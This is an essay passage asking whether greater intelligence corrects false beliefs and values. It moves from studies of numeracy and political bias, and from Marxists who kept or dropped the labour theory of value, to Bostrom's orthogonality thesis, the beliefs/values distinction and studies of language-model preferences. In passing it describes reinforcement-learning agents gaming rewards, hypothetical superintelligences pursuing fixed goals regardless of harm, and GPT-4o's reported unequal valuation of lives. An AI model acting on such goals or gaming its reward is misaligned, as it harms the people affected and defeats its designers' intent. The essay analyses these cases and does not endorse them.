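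Later studies have not found that numeracy makes this bias worse. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) repeated the test on five contentious issues with a large, nationally representative sample of Americans. People still read a table more accurately when its result suited their politics, even after the researchers controlled for their prior beliefs. But more numerate people were more accurate whether or not the result suited them. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* mentions another replication, which was preregistered and also did not find that numeracy increases the bias.

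It doesn't seem to make the bias much better either. The psychologist Keith Stanovich studies myside bias, the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in favour of one's own side. In 2007 he and Richard West reported two experiments with 1,484 university students, who rated disputed factual claims that bore on their own lives, such as a claim about smoking that smokers might not want to believe. Across eight comparisons, they found very little evidence that the students with higher cognitive ability were less biased. (University students differ less in ability than the whole population does, so the experiments may have missed a modest effect.)

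Ability therefore seems to help people read a table correctly without making them less biased. This fits the dispute over labour values and prices, where both sides can do the calculations. It also means that intelligence removes some false beliefs, since a person who misreads fewer tables makes fewer mistakes, even if the remaining ones tend to favour his own side.

If intelligence removed beliefs like the labour theory, we might expect more intelligent people to think better of free markets. Jedinger and Burger (2021), in *Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?*, combined 20 independent results covering 46,426 people and found that people with higher test scores had slightly more conservative economic opinions. The correlation was 0.07, so the scores accounted for about half of one per cent of the differences in opinion, and results varied enormously between studies.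 The studies covered opinions on matters such as taxes, welfare and regulation, and did not directly measure belief in the labour theory.

Even this small correlation may owe little to reasoning. In American survey data on 3,375 people, Jedinger and Burger found signs that people with higher ability were more conservative about the economy because they earned more. Accepting profit because of a higher salary does not refute the objections to it. The data also suggested that higher ability made people less conservative about the economy through its effect on their need for certainty. The prediction would have more support if the correlation arose because intelligent people understand economics better and think more like economists, but Jedinger and Burger emphasise their results on income and certainty.

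### People who gave the theory up and people who kept it

George Bernard Shaw defended Marx's theory of value in print in 1885, against an attack by Philip Wicksteed, a Unitarian minister who had taken up the new economics of marginal utility. Shaw then studied the subject with Wicksteed and others, and decided that Wicksteed was right. He remained a socialist for the rest of his life. In *Fabian Essays in Socialism* (1889), he still argued against unearned income, but now based his case on Ricardo's theory of rent.

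Two British Marxists, Ronald Meek and Maurice Dobb, reacted differently to the work of Piero Sraffa. Meek had written one of the best-known modern defences of the labour theory, *Studies in the Labour Theory of Value* (1956), but by the 1970s he thought Sraffa's methods could achieve much of what Marx had wanted the theory to achieve. Dobb had helped Sraffa edit Ricardo's writings and understood Sraffa's results as well as almost anyone, yet he still thought the theory worth keeping as a description of production, an interpretation Sen later took from him. It would be silly to attribute this difference to Meek being more intelligent.

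Most economists have of course given the theory up, and as a group they are good at reasoning. But they have also spent years learning a rival theory from people who already accepted it, so their agreement doesn't show what intelligence would have done without the training. (Marxists who point to clever Marxists face the same difficulty.)

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

These people might all have changed their minds if they had been far more intelligent than any human. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that intelligence would not have given them any particular final goal. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal. The name refers to the perpendicular axes of a graph of intelligence against goals, because he thinks a possible mind could be nearly anywhere on it. An artificial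 intelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines, and be superbly good at it.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A man who doesn't care about agony he will suffer on future Tuesdays could still have this skill, so he need not be unintelligent. Bostrom can therefore leave open whether Parfit was right to call such a man irrational.

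Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act would support Bostrom's thesis, because then no discovery could give an agent a new final goal. The thesis could still hold if Hume is wrong and moral beliefs can move people to act, because an agent might have some other desire strong enough to override those beliefs, or might be very intelligent without ever acquiring them.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that a highly intelligent mind could keep believing that goods always sell at their labour values, because he counts prediction as part of intelligence. A machine whose only goal was to abolish profit would need to predict prices and the behaviour of employers and workers. If it held that belief, it would keep getting the price of old whisky wrong. The more intelligent it became, the sooner it would drop the belief, though its goal could stay the same. It would be more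 likely to keep a false belief if nothing it did depended on that belief, or if holding the belief was itself the goal. For example, a party member who wants above all to remain a loyal Marxist could use his intelligence to avoid the evidence.

Stuart Armstrong defends the orthogonality thesis in *General purpose intelligence*, but he admits that it is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent couldn't function if its goal were so complicated that checking it took five years each time. He therefore limits the thesis to goals that are simple enough to use and don't refer to the agent's own intelligence. The goal of abolishing profit meets both conditions.

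Armstrong mainly argues against the idea that all very intelligent machines would end up with the same few goals. If they did, people who tried to build one with a different goal would always fail, even if they knew about the danger and did everything they could to prevent it. He quotes an online commenter who asked how good at chess a computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Armstrong's argument is strong against the view that intelligence guarantees good values, but weaker against the view that intelligence usually improves them, because he is mostly concerned with what could exist.

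### Whether an intelligent agent would reconsider its goals

People sometimes decide that a goal they have been pursuing isn't worthwhile. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected to Bostrom that a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, ought to be able to do this too. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung illustrates their argument with a machine that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. On this argument, a machine that reasons better than we do about everything else should also reason better about morality, and so see that making paperclips is not a worthwhile aim.

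Dung replies that the machine might understand this fully and not care. Under the thesis, intelligence is independent of final goals, but it need not be independent of moral understanding. The machine could write the best papers on ethics ever published and still go on making paperclips. It could also reconsider its goal, but it would normally have no motive to change it, because it would make fewer paperclips if it stopped wanting them. In a summary of his paper, Dung compares the machine to a footballer who wants his team to win. If the footballer changed that goal, he might join the other side and harm the team he supports now.

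This is convincing about the paperclip machine, but less so about people. A Marxist usually wants several things, such as fairness, prosperity and security for his family, and can use some of them to criticise the others. Dung accepts that people often revise their aims. He suggests that their final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which they don't revise. That definition is too narrow to include a view about justice. He also suggests that intelligence and final goals may be independent in machines but not in people. If so, we can infer little from the orthogonality thesis about what would happen to the Marxist.

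Dung also reports an argument from the mathematician Olle Häggström. Suppose that there are moral truths, that a superintelligence could know them, and that nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without being moved to do it. Then it seems that a superintelligence must be moved to act well. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists on these questions accepted or leaned towards the existence of moral truths, and about 41 per cent towards the link between judgement and motive. Dung answers that the link concerns what counts as a sincere moral judgement. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, a philosopher who accepts the link will say that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but the link will not have prevented the killing.

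In the summary of his paper, Dung borrows a historical argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson for connecting intelligence with good values. Very few great scientists supported the Nazis, and many left Germany and spoke out against Hitler. The argument is weak. Many of those who left were Jewish, and a law of April 1933 drove Jewish professors out of German universities, so they did not need unusual insight to see what was wrong with the regime. The Nobel laureates in physics Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark were also enthusiastic Nazis.

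Dung's evidence about machines comes from reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by giving it a numerical reward when it does what its designers have chosen to encourage. Engineers can use almost any reward. Some systems that play video games have become very good at going round in circles to collect points, which no sensible player would want to do. Dung leaves open whether engineers could choose rewards this freely and still produce a much wider range of abilities.

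### Whether beliefs and goals can be separated

The orthogonality thesis assumes that an agent's goals are one thing and its beliefs another. In *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai asks why we divide people's preferences in this way, and why we then think of beliefs as right or wrong but are much less willing to say so of values. He notes that the same preferences can be described in more than one way. For example, Nora and Tom are deciding whether to go on strike:

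| | Chance of success | What success is worth | What failure costs | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 20% | 60 | 5 | (0.2 × 60) − (0.8 × 5) = 8 |
| Tom | 50% | 24 | 8 | (0.5 × 24) − (0.5 × 8) = 8 |

Both will strike. Their other choices can match too, provided Nora cares correspondingly more than Tom about whatever happens if the strike succeeds, and correspondingly less about whatever happens if it fails. Someone who saw only their actions could not tell whether they differed in beliefs or in values.

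If asked, most people can say what they expect and what they want. A tentative answer in the discussion under Dai's post is that people separate the two so that they can tell each other about them. If Tom has been talking to the strike committee, he can tell Nora the odds, and she can use them regardless of what she wants from the strike. Dai claims only that nobody understands the division well enough to rule out that it is an accident of human evolution.

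His question matters for anyone who hopes to correct people's beliefs and leave their values alone. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky once proposed a machine that would do roughly this for all of humanity, and Dai points out that it would have to tell beliefs from values. Although the two can be hard to tell apart, the price of yarn is still a matter of fact. If Nora and Tom disagree about what a pound of yarn sold for last week, they can check the mill's books.

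Some critics of the orthogonality thesis go further and argue that real minds don't cleanly separate beliefs from values. People form their values partly by talking and thinking about them, as when someone reads the philosopher Peter Singer and gives up meat. They also state their values in terms of their beliefs about the world, which change as they learn. Suppose a socialist wants every worker to receive the value she has created. He then reads Cohen and becomes convinced that if value depends on the labour now required to make a product, the worker's past labour did not create that value. He might now want her to have the yarn she made, or pay in proportion to her effort, or a share in the mill. His old wish doesn't determine which of these he should want, so he can't just correct the belief and keep the goal.

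On this view, greater intelligence tends to change people's values without leading everyone to the same ones. It would probably also make them more consistent. An intelligent agent has a reason to get rid of circular preferences if others can exploit them to take its money, and a simple agent may not have the computing power to keep a large set of preferences in order. This view seems to describe people better than the idea that their goals stay fixed while their beliefs change. It is hard to test, though, because nobody has found a good way to measure how much values depend on intelligence.

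### Goals that refer to something we can investigate

Others accept the orthogonality thesis but argue that some goals are still open to correction. The paperclip machine's goal is precisely specified, but someone who gives a machine the goal of promoting people's wellbeing, or adopts it herself, may not know what wellbeing consists of. If we can investigate this, a more intelligent agent will understand wellbeing better and act differently while keeping the same goal.

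This could matter a good deal to an argument about profit. A socialist who wants spinners to live well might assume that they need higher wages above all, then find that they suffer more from night shifts and having no say in how the mill runs. She would still want them to live well, but she would change her demands. Her demand for higher wages was non-basic in Sen's sense, because it depended on a belief about what spinners need to live well.

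The argument works only if the agent's goal is the property itself and not somebody's current description of it. Suppose engineers in 1800 had built a superintelligence to do whatever most people approved of. It might have preserved slavery in countries where most people approved of slavery. A machine built to do what was good for everyone, including slaves, would have had a reason to find out what slavery did to them.

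Investigation can correct many mistakes about how to make people's lives better, but it may not settle what a better life is. Researchers can find out which spinners are in pain, which say they are satisfied and which have achieved what they set out to do. If these measures give conflicting results, someone has to decide which of them, if any, is wellbeing. Moore would have said that this question stays open after all the measurements are in.

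Supporters of the argument suggest testing it on AI systems. If more intelligent systems agreed more about ethics without being trained on moral writing, that would be some evidence that there was something to discover. The test would be hard to run because language models learn from huge amounts of human text full of moral opinions.

### The preferences of language models

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether more capable language models have more coherent preferences. They asked models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a number of lives. They repeated each question with the options in both orders, so that a model that always picked the first option would count as indifferent. Then they tried to give each outcome a score that would predict the model's choices, allowing for some randomness.

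The scores fitted the choices of more capable models better, and those models' preferences were less circular. Tossing a coin to choose between each pair of three outcomes would produce circular preferences a quarter of the time, but the largest models had them less than 1 per cent of the time. This supports the claim that intelligence removes inconsistent values, at least for answers to questions of this kind. The experiment included models such as GPT-4o, which newer models have far surpassed, so it doesn't show whether the trend has continued.

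The researchers also found preferences they considered alarming. They calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Someone who thinks all lives are equally valuable would call this a serious moral mistake, even though the choices behind it were fairly consistent.

In a later paper, *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the preferences of leading language models changed a good deal with how the questions were presented. Mazeika's team made the models choose one of two outcomes, so a model that valued two lives equally could show it only by giving different answers on different occasions. The scores may therefore describe how a model answers one kind of questionnaire, not how it would share out medicine.

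Mazeika's team found that more capable models also had more similar preferences. Companies train these models on much of the same text, and the researchers suspected that this was the cause. Supporters of discoverable values hope for such agreement, but shared training text could produce it even if the preferences were mistaken.

Even perfect coherence would not show that a model's values were correct. If all the scores that describe its preferences were multiplied by −1, the model would prefer whatever it used to like least, and would choose a death over a rescue. Its preferences would be no more circular than before, and the new scores would predict its choices as well as the old ones did.
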